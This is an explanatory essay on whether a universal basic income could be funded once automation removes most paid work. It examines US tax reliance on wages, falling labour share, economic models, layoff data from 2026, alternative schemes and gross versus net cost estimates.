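# Could a basic income support a society that has automated most paid work? The arguments, the cost estimates and the evidence

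## What a basic income is, and why automation changes how it is funded

A basic income, usually called universal basic income or UBI, is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no requirement to work. The idea dates back to at least 1797, when the English radical Thomas Spence proposed that local communities take their land into common ownership and share the rents among all their members. In the same year Thomas Paine proposed a tax on inherited land to pay for grants to the young and pensions for the old. Modern proposals mostly rely on the income tax instead, which in practice means taxing wages. If machines do most of the work that people now do for pay, more people will need the payment while the wages that would have funded it shrink.

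A country might therefore be able to afford a basic income today, when most adults earn a wage and return part of the payment in tax, but not once most wages have disappeared. It could also become easier to afford if machines make the country much richer and the government manages to collect a good share of the gain.

### One household, four kinds of help

A basic income is usually defined as a regular cash payment to everyone, made to each person rather than each household, with no test of means or willingness to work. This definition comes from *About basic income*, a page by the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an educational charity.

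In a couple with a small child, one partner might earn $53,000 a year, about what the typical American worker earns, while the other looks after the child. A basic income of $16,000 per adult would give them $32,000 a year on top of the wage. They would pay some of that back in higher taxes, so economists distinguish the total paid out from the net cost, which is the amount that moves from net payers to net recipients. If software took over the job, the couple would lose the wage but still receive the $32,000.

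A guaranteed income tops up low incomes and shrinks as other income rises. Stanford's *What is Basic Income* defines a basic income as going to everyone in the community and a guaranteed income as going to selected residents. If the couple's maximum is again $32,000 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar they earn, they receive $5,500 while the job lasts and the full $32,000 after it ends. Ontario's government tested a payment of this kind, offering a single person up to 16,989 Canadian dollars a year and a couple up to 24,027, less half of anything they earned. An explainer from the London School of Economics (LSE) objects that such payments are neither individual nor unconditional.

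A one-off stimulus cheque of $2,400 would cover a little over two weeks of the lost wage. Free childcare might be worth more to this family and would let the second partner look for work, but they could not use it to pay the rent. BIEN's definition excludes the cheque because it does not recur and the childcare because it is not cash.

While most people earn wages, a basic income and a guaranteed income look very different in a government's accounts, because a basic income goes to everyone and a guaranteed income goes to a minority. The difference narrows as wages disappear. If nobody earned wages, both schemes would pay the full amount to nearly everyone, and people would disagree only about whether those who live on dividends and rents should get it too.

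People use the label "basic income" loosely, which matters when they cite trials as evidence. The IMF's *What Is Universal Basic Income* (2018) lists some of the schemes given that name: cash for a selected group of unemployed people in Finland, payments to adults in Kenya for 12 years, and payments to randomly chosen households in California.

### Two sizes of payment

BIEN's definition does not specify an amount, and according to LSE the network's national affiliates disagree about whether a payment too small to live on counts as a basic income. The amount matters a great deal in a society with little paid work, because "a basic income could sustain us" can mean two things.

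A floor payment is a basic income near the poverty line, about $16,000 a year per adult in the United States, which keeps people out of destitution. A replacement payment is a basic income near today's typical earnings, about $53,000 per adult, which maintains the typical worker's living standard. The couple above would receive $32,000 a year from the floor payment, some 40% below the wage they lost. They would receive $106,000 from the replacement payment, twice what they had, because it also goes to the partner who had no wage. A couple with two median earners would receive about what they had earned.

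The United States has roughly 270 million adults and a GDP of about $32 trillion, according to projections in the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). A floor payment to every adult would therefore cost about $4.3 trillion, or 13.5% of GDP, and a replacement payment about $14.3 trillion, or 45%, before taxes recover any of the money. Elon Musk talks of a "universal high income", which sounds closer to the larger figure, but Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*, reports that Musk has said little else about what it would look like.

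### How much rests on wages

Economists divide the income from production into a labour share, which is paid for work, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other assets. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share in the business sector outside farming at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and factory jobs moving abroad, and says automation is a more recent influence. The capital share had therefore been growing for decades before today's AI.

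Even so, most households still live on wages. American employers were paying wages and salaries at an annual rate of $12.4 trillion in the third quarter of 2024, according to the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED data series *Gross domestic income* (2024). That is more than twice the federal government's total annual revenue, and no existing programme could replace it.

The government also relies on these wages for tax revenue. A tax base is what is taxed, such as wages, profits or consumption, and CBO's figures for fiscal 2025 show which taxes raise the most revenue.

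| Federal revenue, fiscal 2025 | Billion dollars | Share of revenue | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 2,656 | 51% | 8.7% |
| Payroll taxes | 1,748 | 33% | 5.8% |
| Corporate income taxes | 452 | 9% | 1.5% |
| Customs duties | 195 | 4% | 0.6% |
| Other | 183 | 3% | 0.6% |
| Total | 5,235 | 100% | 17.2% |

Payroll taxes, which fund Social Security and part of Medicare, are entirely taxes on labour. Employers nominally pay about half, but CBPP's *Where Does Federal Tax Revenue Come From* cites research showing that they pass their half on to workers as lower wages.

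Adding the top two rows gives the figure that turns up most often in this debate. Price and Suresh's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2026), a study for the research institute RAND, reports that 84% of federal revenue in 2024 came from individual income and payroll taxes, and treats both as taxes on labour income. That somewhat overstates labour's share, since people also pay income tax on dividends, capital gains, interest and pensions. View from the Peak's *How the US Tax Code Subsidizes Artificial Cognition* quotes a Tax Policy Center estimate of $271 billion in 2025 from long-term gains and qualified dividends alone, and subtracting that leaves about 79%. Income and payroll taxes withheld by employers made up 73% of receipts in the first five months of fiscal 2026 ($1,535 billion of $2,098 billion), according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026), but that leaves out what the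 self-employed pay directly. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood put the share at about three quarters, which seems the fairest round number.

Other countries' tax revenue depends on wages to differing degrees. In Britain, income tax and national insurance contributions brought in 42% of tax revenue in 2024/25, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. British revenue is more exposed to a fall in wages than this lower figure suggests, because consumption taxes also depend on wages, which most households use to buy things.

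### The budget condition

Whether a government can keep paying a basic income comes down to one inequality, with every item measured as a share of GDP:

payment ≤ (tax base × rate actually collected) − other public spending

If there are several taxes, the term in brackets is the sum over all of them. The rate actually collected is measured after deductions, exemptions and avoidance, and can be far below the rate in the statute. A government can break the condition for years by borrowing, but the interest adds to its other spending and makes the condition harder to meet.

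The United States already fails this condition without a basic income. Federal revenue in fiscal 2025 was 17.2% of GDP and spending was 23.1%, so the right-hand side was about minus 6%. The gap is not closing. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports receipts of $4.8 trillion and outlays of $6.8 trillion over the first 11 months of fiscal 2026, and CBO projects spending of 24.4% of GDP and revenue of 17.8% in 2036. A floor payment would need new taxes, cuts to programmes it could replace, or both.

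Automation moves every term in the inequality, and the terms do not all move the same way.

Automation could make a basic income easier to fund by raising GDP, since a payment of fixed size would then be a smaller share of output. But revenue does not rise by the full amount of the extra output. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) reprints part of an analysis by Iselin and Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab, who estimate that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030 and that a fall in labour's share of income would reduce the gain. Even if the whole sum arrived in a single year, it would cover about a twentieth of the total cost of the floor payment.

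Automation shifts the tax base from wages to profits. Price and Suresh add that losing highly paid office jobs would reduce tax revenue most, because high earners receive so much of the taxable income. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that the tax base would erode only if labour's share of income fell dramatically and for many years. It considers this highly unlikely because displaced workers find other jobs. That argument is about how likely mass automation is, so it does not apply to a society that has already automated most paid work, where the dramatic fall has happened.

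The top US federal tax rate is also higher on wages, at 37%, than on corporate profits, at 21%, or long-term capital gains, at 23.8%, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). The gap in what governments collect may be wider. Michel, a critic of taxes on AI, quotes in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo that labour bears an effective tax rate of about 25%, and equipment and software about 5%. One reason for such gaps, illustrated in Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, is that a company pays tax only on profit left after deductions, while a $100,000 salary yields income tax and social contributions at once.

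Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* makes the opposing case that labour and capital both face top federal rates of about 40% and average rates of close to half that, and that the apparent gap is mostly due to accounting timing. The 40% for capital can be reconstructed from two taxes. The corporate tax takes $21 of every $100 in profit, and if the owners then pay 23.8% on the remaining $79, the total tax is almost $40. But the second tax applies only if the owners are taxable, and Axios points out that tax-protected retirement accounts and charitable endowments hold much of the country's capital.

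As a rough calculation, suppose the government collects 25% of all labour income and 5% of all capital income. At today's labour share of 53%, it collects 15.6% of output, close to what the US federal government collects now. If the labour share falls to 10%, it collects 7%. If both kinds of income are instead taxed at 20%, as the Cato view implies, it collects 20% at either labour share, and automation does not reduce revenue. The 5% rate is too low for capital as a whole, since it is the estimate for equipment and software only. Even so, revenue depends more on the rate collected from capital than on how fast jobs disappear.

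There may also be less profit to tax than people expect. Price and Suresh model two ways of pricing AI. If a few monopolists own it, most of the lost wages become their profits, and corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. If AI is available at close to its running cost, competition eliminates profit margins and lowers prices, so profits shrink along with wages and the gain goes to buyers. Tax receipts would then fall, but a smaller basic income would buy the same groceries.

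The last two terms are the payment itself and other public spending. While people have jobs, a floor payment supplements their wages. Once the jobs are gone, it is the only income many of them have, and the pressure to raise it towards a replacement payment would be hard to resist. Other spending could rise or fall. More people would need help with housing and medical bills, but some existing benefits would become redundant, and machines might make public services cheaper to run.

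### Where things stand in 2026

No country has a full basic income, meaning one large enough to live on. Mongolia paid a partial one from 2010 to 2012, and Iran still pays one. Mass unemployment has not arrived either. HRD America reported that the US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026.

Politicians have begun to raise the idea. In January 2026 Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the Financial Times that industries AI wipes out would need a soft landing, with "some sort of UBI" alongside retraining, as Rogelberg reports. Stockwood had earlier suggested taxing technology companies to pay for it. In Germany the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in March that an unconditional basic income could be part of the answer to AI's effects on work. By October, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*, he had dropped the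 term as too loaded but still wanted to look closely at the concept. He also wants to tax revenue from AI, but would use the money for retraining and rebuilding the labour market.

The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, was more guarded when asked about a basic income at a government summit in early November. According to Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026), he said he saw its many drawbacks, but that AI would change working life so fundamentally that Germans would have to think about many of these questions in the coming years. Mureithi's article for BIEN, *AI, the Future of Work* (2026), describes him as more favourable, agreeing that the question deserves serious consideration.

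Mureithi also asks whether the payment would be a safety net for people whose jobs AI has taken or everyone's share in what AI produces. Kirsten Herrmann of the German campaign group Mein Grundeinkommen, whom Mureithi cites, wants a basic income in place before the labour market breaks down, while most of the people who would pay for it still have wages.

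## The argument from automation to a basic income, premise by premise

Herrmann's advice to act before the labour market breaks down makes sense only if it will break down and a basic income is the right thing to have ready, and a good deal lies between those two claims. Spelled out, the case has four premises:

1. Automation will remove most paid work, or push wages below what a person can live on.
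2. The automated economy will produce enough to support everybody.
3. Income from that production will not reach people who own no assets unless government moves it to them.
4. An equal cash payment to everyone is the best way to move it.

The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. For example, if pension funds owned the machines on behalf of almost everyone, people could lose their jobs and still live on the profits. If people lacked nurses and flats, cash might be the wrong thing to give them.

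### Whether wages would survive

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare several futures using one simple model of production. Physical capital, meaning buildings, equipment, computers and robots, produces goods when people, AI or both do the thinking work of directing it. Capital and thinking work limit each other, because more of one is of little use without more of the other. The economists then ask whether people and AI also limit each other, or whether AI can replace people.

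Their equations for the shares of income give a ratio between what AI earns for its owners and what people earn from thinking work:

AI income ÷ human income = ((1 − β) ÷ β) × (AI ÷ H)^ω

H is the amount of human thinking work, AI the amount of machine thinking work, and β the weight of human work in production. The exponent ω is negative if people and AI need each other, and lies between 0 and 1 if AI can replace people. Growiec and colleagues assume that the amount of AI grows much faster than the amount of human work. If β is one half and there are 100 units of AI work for each unit of human work, AI's owners earn one cent for each dollar that goes to people when ω is −1, and ten dollars when ω is 0.5. With 10,000 units of AI work for each unit of human work, they earn a hundredth of a cent and a hundred dollars.

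In the scenario where AI remains a tool, ω stays negative. A lawyer with software that does the work of ten research assistants still has limited time to read what it finds, so extra software soon adds little and its price falls. AI's owners take a growing share of income while good systems are scarce, but their share then shrinks towards zero and labour recovers what it lost.

If AI can take over some essential tasks completely and others not at all, labour's share may stay down for longer, but it still recovers. For example, a court case might need 20 hours of research and 20 hours in front of a judge, all at $50 an hour, with people earning the whole $2,000. If AI takes over the research and its owners charge $40 an hour while capable systems are scarce, the case costs $1,800 and people earn $1,000 of it, or 56%. Once competition and better chips cut the price of the research to $1 an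 hour, the case costs $1,020 and people earn 98% of it. Economists call this shift in spending towards work that productivity gains have not reached Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol.

That recovery could be hard to live through. Half the paid hours are lost unless clients bring twice as many cases, and the researchers have to become advocates. Growiec and colleagues describe where the economy ends up but give no dates for the transition.

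Under full automation, no essential task remains that only people can do. ω is positive throughout, and labour's share of national income goes to zero. The share earned by AI software may rise sharply for a while, but it also goes to zero, because its owners can copy the software onto every existing machine. Machines stay scarce, so the share earned by chips, robots and other physical capital approaches 100%.

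A vanishing labour share does not by itself mean falling wages. If output grew fivefold while labour's share fell from 53% to 10%, total pay would be only slightly below today's. But competition from AI could push wages down. Growiec and colleagues expect workers whose jobs AI can do completely to earn only what it costs to have AI do them. If a system can do an office job for $2 an hour, no employer has a reason to pay a person more, and 2,000 hours at $2 comes to $4,000 a year, a quarter of the floor payment. They add that manual work may take longer to automate than cognitive work, so manual workers could do well for a time.

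Ryan Bourne, an economist at the Cato Institute, expects people to stay employed. In *Debatable*, Bourne (2026) argues that better AI does not eliminate comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from dividing up work even when one is better at everything, because the better one's time is limited. As machines do more of some tasks, he argues, people move to others, and whole new industries appear. This is a good reason to think some work will remain, but it sets no lower limit on pay. While chips are scarce, their owners use them where they earn most and leave other jobs to people at decent wages. If anyone can build more chips cheaply, the wage at which it is worth hiring a person falls with the price of the chips.

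Much therefore depends on whether any essential tasks remain that AI cannot do. A lasting preference for human nurses, teachers or priests would have the same effect. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave people's preferences unspecified, and concede that a fuller model might include forces that soften the trends they describe.

### How far it had gone by late 2026

ITIF calculated how far labour's share would have to fall before tax revenue dropped. It starts with a share of 57%, the 2023 level on the measure ITIF uses, and revenue of $4.7 trillion, which a year of ordinary growth would raise to $4.9 trillion. ITIF assumes that the government loses 17% of any lost wages in tax, so with GDP close to $29 trillion, each one-point fall in labour's share removes about $50 billion of revenue. Cancelling the $200 billion gain from growth would therefore require the share to fall to roughly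 52% in a single year. Growth would bring revenue back above its starting point the following year unless the share kept falling, to about 47% in the second year and 21% by the tenth.

ITIF's arithmetic is sound and in one respect cautious, because it subtracts the tax on lost wages without adding any tax on the profits that replace them. But it compares revenue in dollars rather than as a share of GDP, and GDP is about 50% larger by the tenth year. A government that still collected $4.7 trillion would then be collecting about 11% of GDP, down from about 17%, while its pension and salary bills had risen with prices and pay. Revenue as a share of GDP is what matters for a basic income, and it starts to fall as soon as labour's share does, unless taxes on profits make up the difference.

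ITIF also observes that labour's share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 points a year over 73 years. The recent fall has been faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics series fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*. That is about 0.4 points a year, a twelfth of the one-year drop in ITIF's example, and at that pace the share would take almost 80 years to reach 21%. A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the same quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which this share is below half.

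Data on jobs show a smaller effect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that unemployment was still low in November, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, in a country with around 160 million jobs. That count leaves out hiring freezes and unfilled vacancies, but it may include cuts that weak sales would have forced anyway. Using a model, Goldman estimated the net loss in AI-affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. At that pace AI would take a century to remove 13 million jobs. The bank also estimates that construction tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

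Monthly counts of layoffs attributed to AI vary too much to show a trend. Employers cited AI for 38,579 planned cuts in May and 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. In November they cited it for 28% of cuts (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026), or about 21,000, and this time many of the companies were insurers and makers of consumer goods. Even so, planned cuts for any reason were 41% lower in the first 11 months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

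The clearest effect is on people starting their careers. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) describes an August study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. Bourne cites similar early evidence from the AI company Anthropic of slower hiring of younger workers in exposed occupations, which layoff counts don't capture, but no rise in unemployment there.

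Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that the bank expects more displacement and has found that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns. Job losses could therefore stay low for a long time and then rise suddenly. Still, if one worker in 11 loses a job, the other ten keep theirs and go on paying tax on their wages, and that is the partly automated economy in which labour's share eventually recovers.

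The evidence from 2026 therefore does not establish the first premise. It does not refute it either, because only about a quarter of American workplaces were using AI, and layoff counts reflect what firms have done with the systems they already had. Whether most paid work disappears depends on systems that firms have not yet put to use.

### Whether there would be enough to share

The United States now produces nearly $120,000 of output per adult each year, more than seven times the floor payment and more than twice the replacement payment. Current output is therefore already large enough to cover either one. But much of it goes to investment, health care, schools and defence, so a payment that is small relative to total output can still be large relative to what is left.

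Forecasts of extra output vary widely. Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* cites a Goldman prediction that AI will add 7% to world GDP over ten years and a McKinsey range of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year. An extra 7% of American GDP would reduce the cost of the floor payment only from 13.5% of GDP to 12.6%. In the framework of Growiec and colleagues, large gains in output and the collapse of labour's share come together, because output depends on scarce human thinking until AI can do every essential task. Under that framework, a society in which nearly everyone needed the payment would also be rich.

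Job losses could come before large gains in output. Suppose a firm replaces a worker paid $53,000 a year with a system that costs $50,000 a year and produces the same output. The firm keeps $3,000, the system's supplier receives $50,000, and the worker receives nothing unless they find another job. A floor payment for that worker would take 30% of the $53,000 that now goes to the firm and the supplier. A replacement payment would take all of it, leaving nothing to cover the chips and electricity. Automation makes the payment easy to afford only when the machine does the work far more cheaply than the person did, or does far more of it.

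Martin Ford, a futurist who wrote *Rise of the Robots*, thinks that replacing office workers may take less capable AI than speeding up growth. He fears that unemployment will rise first and cause a recession that could slow AI's progress before the benefits arrive.

### Who would receive the income

Wages spread income widely because everyone has one brain and nobody can accumulate more, whereas people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. For the United States, Growiec and colleagues cite a coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Under full automation the distribution of income comes to match the distribution of capital, so if ownership stayed as it is today, the coefficient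 for income would rise from about 0.42 towards those for wealth and shares.

Some income would reach people without new laws. Many households hold shares through a pension, and relatives and charities would help some of the rest. Competition among AI suppliers could also make most goods much cheaper, but lower prices do not help someone with no income, and automation does not make more land for housing. The third premise is almost self-evident for a person with no wage, no assets and no family, but it leaves open how many such people there would be and how much existing programmes, from state pensions to food aid, would do for them.

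Countries that own little of the technology would find it harder to fund a basic income. If foreign companies own the AI, part of the income leaves the country. Growiec and colleagues point out that this can narrow inequality within the country, because everyone there has less. They also warn that owners can move capital abroad to escape tax. A country that loses income and capital this way might have many people in need and very little to tax.

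A basic income narrows the dollar gap between people's incomes only through the tax that funds it. If a landlord and a former clerk each receive $16,000, the payment alone leaves the gap between them unchanged. A basic income funded by taxing consumption would therefore redistribute less than one funded by taxing the owners of machines.

Ford also argues that moving the income would serve the owners' own interest. He told Quartz that it does not matter if machines make everything, "but people have to have money to buy it". A firm that replaces its staff saves their wages, but when every firm does so, they all lose customers, even though their factories could produce more than ever.

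The usual reply is that somebody always receives the income from what a country sells. A dollar that a firm saves on wages goes to its owners, to its AI supplier, or to customers through lower prices, and they can spend or invest it. The top tenth of American earners already accounted for nearly half of all consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, the highest share since the data began in 1989, according to Moody's Analytics figures in Quartz. Investment can also absorb a great deal of income. Goldman calculates that AI hardware investment in the United States has risen by $697 billion, or 2.1% of GDP, since 2022. In a fully automated economy, chips and robots would be the scarce resources, so owners would have a strong reason to build more of them.

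The figure on the top tenth can also support the opposite conclusion. These households make more than $250,000 a year, and many of them are salaried professionals whose jobs AI threatens. If they lose their pay, shareholders may not buy the restaurant meals and kitchen renovations in their place, at least not at once. People cut their spending within weeks of losing a salary, but a new data centre takes years to plan and build, so a recession can happen in the meantime. Economists have also built models in which competing firms automate more than is good even for their owners.

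It still does not follow that owners would gain by funding their own customers. Suppose a government takes $100 from them in tax and gives it to people with no income, who spend it all on the owners' products. The owners get their $100 back but give up the goods. They lose very little if their machines would otherwise have stood idle, but up to $100 worth if the machines could have made something they wanted for themselves. Ford's argument is a good one for supporting incomes during an abrupt transition, but it does not show that an automated economy would stall without mass consumers, and it might not persuade owners who would rather build more robots. The better reason to redistribute income is that people without any would otherwise go hungry.

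### Cash for everyone, or something else

The obvious alternative to a basic income is a guaranteed income. In a group of 100 adults, suppose some have jobs paying $53,000 and the rest have no income or assets. A basic income pays all 100 adults $16,000 each. A guaranteed income also pays up to $16,000, but it falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, so the people with jobs receive nothing.

| Adults with jobs, out of 100 | Cost of basic income | Cost of guaranteed income | All wages |
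|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $1.60 million | $0.32 million | $4.24 million |
| 50 | $1.60 million | $0.80 million | $2.65 million |
| 10 | $1.60 million | $1.44 million | $0.53 million |

With 80 people in work, the guaranteed income costs a fifth as much as the basic income. A 7.5% tax on wages covers it, compared with 38% for the basic income. Some of the difference is bookkeeping, because workers each pay $20,000 towards the basic income and get $16,000 back, so they lose $4,000 overall, the same as under the guaranteed income. But the higher tax rate also means that workers keep less of each additional dollar they earn.

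With ten people in work, the guaranteed income costs a tenth less than the basic income because it doesn't pay the people who still have jobs. That saving matters less than the last column, which shows that both schemes cost more than all the group's wages combined. Even a 100% tax on wages couldn't fully fund either scheme, so the government would have to raise most of the money from people who own assets.

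The Swiss government's costing of a basic income proposal, which 77% of voters rejected in a 2016 referendum, shows this dependence. The proposal would have paid each adult 2,500 francs a month and each child 625, at a total cost of about 208 billion francs a year, or some 30% of GDP. The government expected to save 55 billion on existing benefits and raise another 128 billion by deducting up to 2,500 francs a month from everybody's earnings, which made the plan work much like a guaranteed income with a 100% withdrawal rate. The 128 billion could not be raised if people had no wages to deduct it from.

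Universality also has merits that do not depend on how many people work. A guaranteed income requires an office that knows everyone's income, and it can pay late or pay the wrong amount when incomes change from month to month. Withdrawing 50 cents of it for each dollar earned acts as a 50% marginal tax rate, on top of other taxes, on people who earn less than $32,000. A society with few jobs left might not want to discourage the people who could still take one. Against this, Daron Acemoglu wrote in 2019 that governments should avoid making transfers to the same people they tax. He also called replacing all other welfare with a basic income a "terrible idea", since people with severe illnesses could lose care so that billionaires could receive a cheque.

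Wage subsidies top up the pay of people in work. They suit a partly automated economy, where workers move into new jobs that may pay less at first. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* recommends two related measures, help with training and wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay lost when someone has to take a lower-paid job. None of these measures gives an income to a person whom nobody will hire. Competition with a cheap machine might leave a worker earning $4,000 a year, and the subsidy would then have to be 300% of the wage to reach the floor payment. Growiec and colleagues find that a tax on capital reduces inequality less when the government returns the money as a labour subsidy than as a basic income.

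A government can also create jobs. This gives work to people no firm will hire, and the public gets cleaner parks or more visits to older people. Each job costs more than giving the person the same sum in cash, because someone has to organise the work and supply the materials. Once machines can do this work for less, the jobs cost more than they produce, and the only reason left to offer them is the benefit people get from working besides the pay.

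Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs consider how much weight that reason should carry in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022). They imagine a planner who divides work and income to maximize total well-being while machines drive wages down. The planner lets people stop working, starting with those who produce least and enjoy their jobs least, because society loses little output and they gain the most from free time. Welfare systems that make people with low productivity work for their benefits do the reverse. People who like the structure and purpose of a job can keep working without a rule that ties the payment to it.

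Korinek and Juelfs allow two exceptions. Work may benefit other people, through social ties or political stability, and a person deciding whether to work has little reason to count that benefit. People may also underestimate how much good their work does them until they have stopped. In either case government has a reason to encourage work, for example by making a payment depend on some hours of work. This supports such a condition only where the work brings those benefits, and a compulsory job with nothing to do probably does not. In the long run, Korinek and Juelfs would prefer society to find other ways of providing what work now provides. Nobody yet knows how well clubs, study, sport and the care of relatives could do that for a whole population.

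Acemoglu's worry is about power. He compares a basic income to the "bread and circuses" of the Roman and Byzantine empires, which placated people without giving them economic opportunities or political agency. Workers can strike, and employers and governments have to take account of that. People who live on a basic income have only their votes, and the owners whose taxes fund it may strongly influence the result.

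The most thorough case for the remaining alternative, free services, comes from Canada, where British Columbia's government appointed an expert panel to study basic income. Its final report is *Covering All the Basics* (Green, Kesselman and Tedds, 2021). According to UBC News' *B.C. has better tools than universal basic income* (2021), the panel concluded that a basic income for all was not the best way to tackle poverty. It argued that people's needs differ too much for a cheque to meet them, and that cash gives people real freedom only once they have health care, education and housing. It made 65 recommendations, including targeted help for young people leaving foster care and for women escaping violence.

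The panel also ran 1,640 simulations of different designs. A universal payment that guaranteed a single person 20,000 Canadian dollars would have cost 51 billion, roughly doubling the province's spending, and income-tested programmes could reduce poverty by a similar amount for far less money. The panel saw little room to fund the payment by closing existing programmes, since children, disabled people and families in an emergency would still need them. Evelyn Forget, an economist at the University of Manitoba who has studied basic income, agreed with the recommendations but thought they did not go far enough.

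Automation would undercut part of this case, because the cost advantage of income-tested help depends on most residents having an income. That advantage would fade, as it does in the example of the 100 adults. The point about differing needs would stand. In a fully automated economy, a wheelchair user and a healthy 25-year-old would get the same $16,000, but the wheelchair user would have to spend a large part of it on care. The panel also gave weight to reciprocity, meaning that people who pay in more than they draw out must still see the system as fair. Reciprocity could become much harder to maintain if a small group of owners paid for almost everybody else, though the owners might also have less claim to have earned their income by their own work.

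Bourne's objection applies to all of these schemes. He sees no point in debating an expensive new entitlement to deal with "a labor-market apocalypse we haven't yet seen". He calculates that paying every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half of today's federal budget. This is a strong argument against starting such payments in 2026, because the great majority of recipients would have jobs and would be funding one another's payments.

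The objection is less persuasive as a reason not to discuss them. If companies do save their layoffs for a recession, the need could grow within months, and governments rarely create a tax or a payment system that fast. A small guaranteed income would meet part of the objection, since it costs little while most people work and expands automatically as jobs disappear. But it would also need funding that grows as wages fall, and a government would have to start arranging that early.

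## Gross cost and net cost

Bourne's $3.7 trillion is a gross cost, which is the payment multiplied by the number of people who receive it. Rossbach and Widerquist (2026), in *The Falling Cost of Basic Income in the United States, 1967–2024*, propose a somewhat larger payment of $16,000 a year for each adult and $8,000 for each child. Its gross cost is $4.86 trillion, or 16.6% of American GDP in 2024. They estimate its net cost, after the taxes that take most of the money back, at $783.7 billion, or 2.67% of GDP. That is about a fifth of Bourne's figure.

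The gross and net figures are both arithmetically correct. Widerquist and Arndt (2023), in *The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom*, attribute six- to tenfold differences between published estimates to the choice between gross and net cost.

In *Universal basic income costs far less than you might think*, Fouksman explains the difference between gross and net cost with a room of 15 people who agree to give everyone in it $2. The gross cost is $30, which the ten richest people cover by putting in $3 each. Those ten also get $2 back, so each is $1 worse off and the net cost is $10. The other five are each $2 better off.

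### From one household to the whole country

To find out who would gain, Rossbach and Widerquist imagine a surtax, meaning an income tax on top of the existing ones. It takes 50% of everything a household receives apart from the basic income. If U is the household's basic income and Y its other income, its net gain is

N = U − 0.5 × Y

The surtax stops at the break-even income, where the tax equals the payment. At a 50% rate, that income is twice the payment. A parent with one child receives $24,000, so the family breaks even at $48,000.

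| Other income | Surtax | Net gain | Final income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| $12,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 | $30,000 |
| $24,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $36,000 |
| $36,000 | $18,000 | $6,000 | $42,000 |
| $48,000 | $24,000 | $0 | $48,000 |

The gross cost of paying this family is $24,000 in every row, but the net cost is $24,000 in the top row and zero in the bottom one. The break-even income rises with household size, from $32,000 for a single adult to $96,000 for two adults with two children and $320,000 for ten adults who share a flat.

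Rossbach and Widerquist then apply the formula to real households, using the Census Bureau's annual income supplement to the Current Population Survey, which samples about 60,000 households. They weight each household by the number of similar households it represents and add up the gains of all those below their break-even income. There were 50.4 million such households in 2024, containing 130 million people.

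By their totals, about $3.04 trillion of the $4.86 trillion goes to households at or above their break-even income, and the surtax takes all of it back. Households below break-even receive the other $1.81 trillion and return $1.03 trillion of it in surtax, which leaves the net cost of $784 billion.

An earlier calculation in *The Cost of Basic Income* (Widerquist, 2017) put the net cost at 2.95% of GDP for 2015 by treating everyone in each $5,000 income band as one household. Rossbach and Widerquist's household-by-household calculation gives 3.70% for the same year. The earlier method underestimated the cost in two ways. It kept charging the surtax to people well past their break-even point, such as a single person on $50,000, and counted the surplus as a saving. It also left out every band above $55,000, although some larger households in those bands, such as a family of six on $90,000,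 would still have gained a little.

The same calculation for each year back to 1967, with the payment held at its 2024 purchasing power, gives a net cost of 9.35% of GDP in 1967, 4.95% in 1995 and 2.67% in 2024. Nearly all of this fall comes from economic growth. In 2024 dollars, the net cost was $756 billion in 1967 and $784 billion in 2024, while GDP grew to 3.6 times its 1967 size. Rossbach and Widerquist acknowledge that the cost of a payment tied to median income, as many European poverty lines are, would not have fallen as much as a share of GDP. People who lived on a basic income for decades would probably expect it to rise with everyone else's standard of living.

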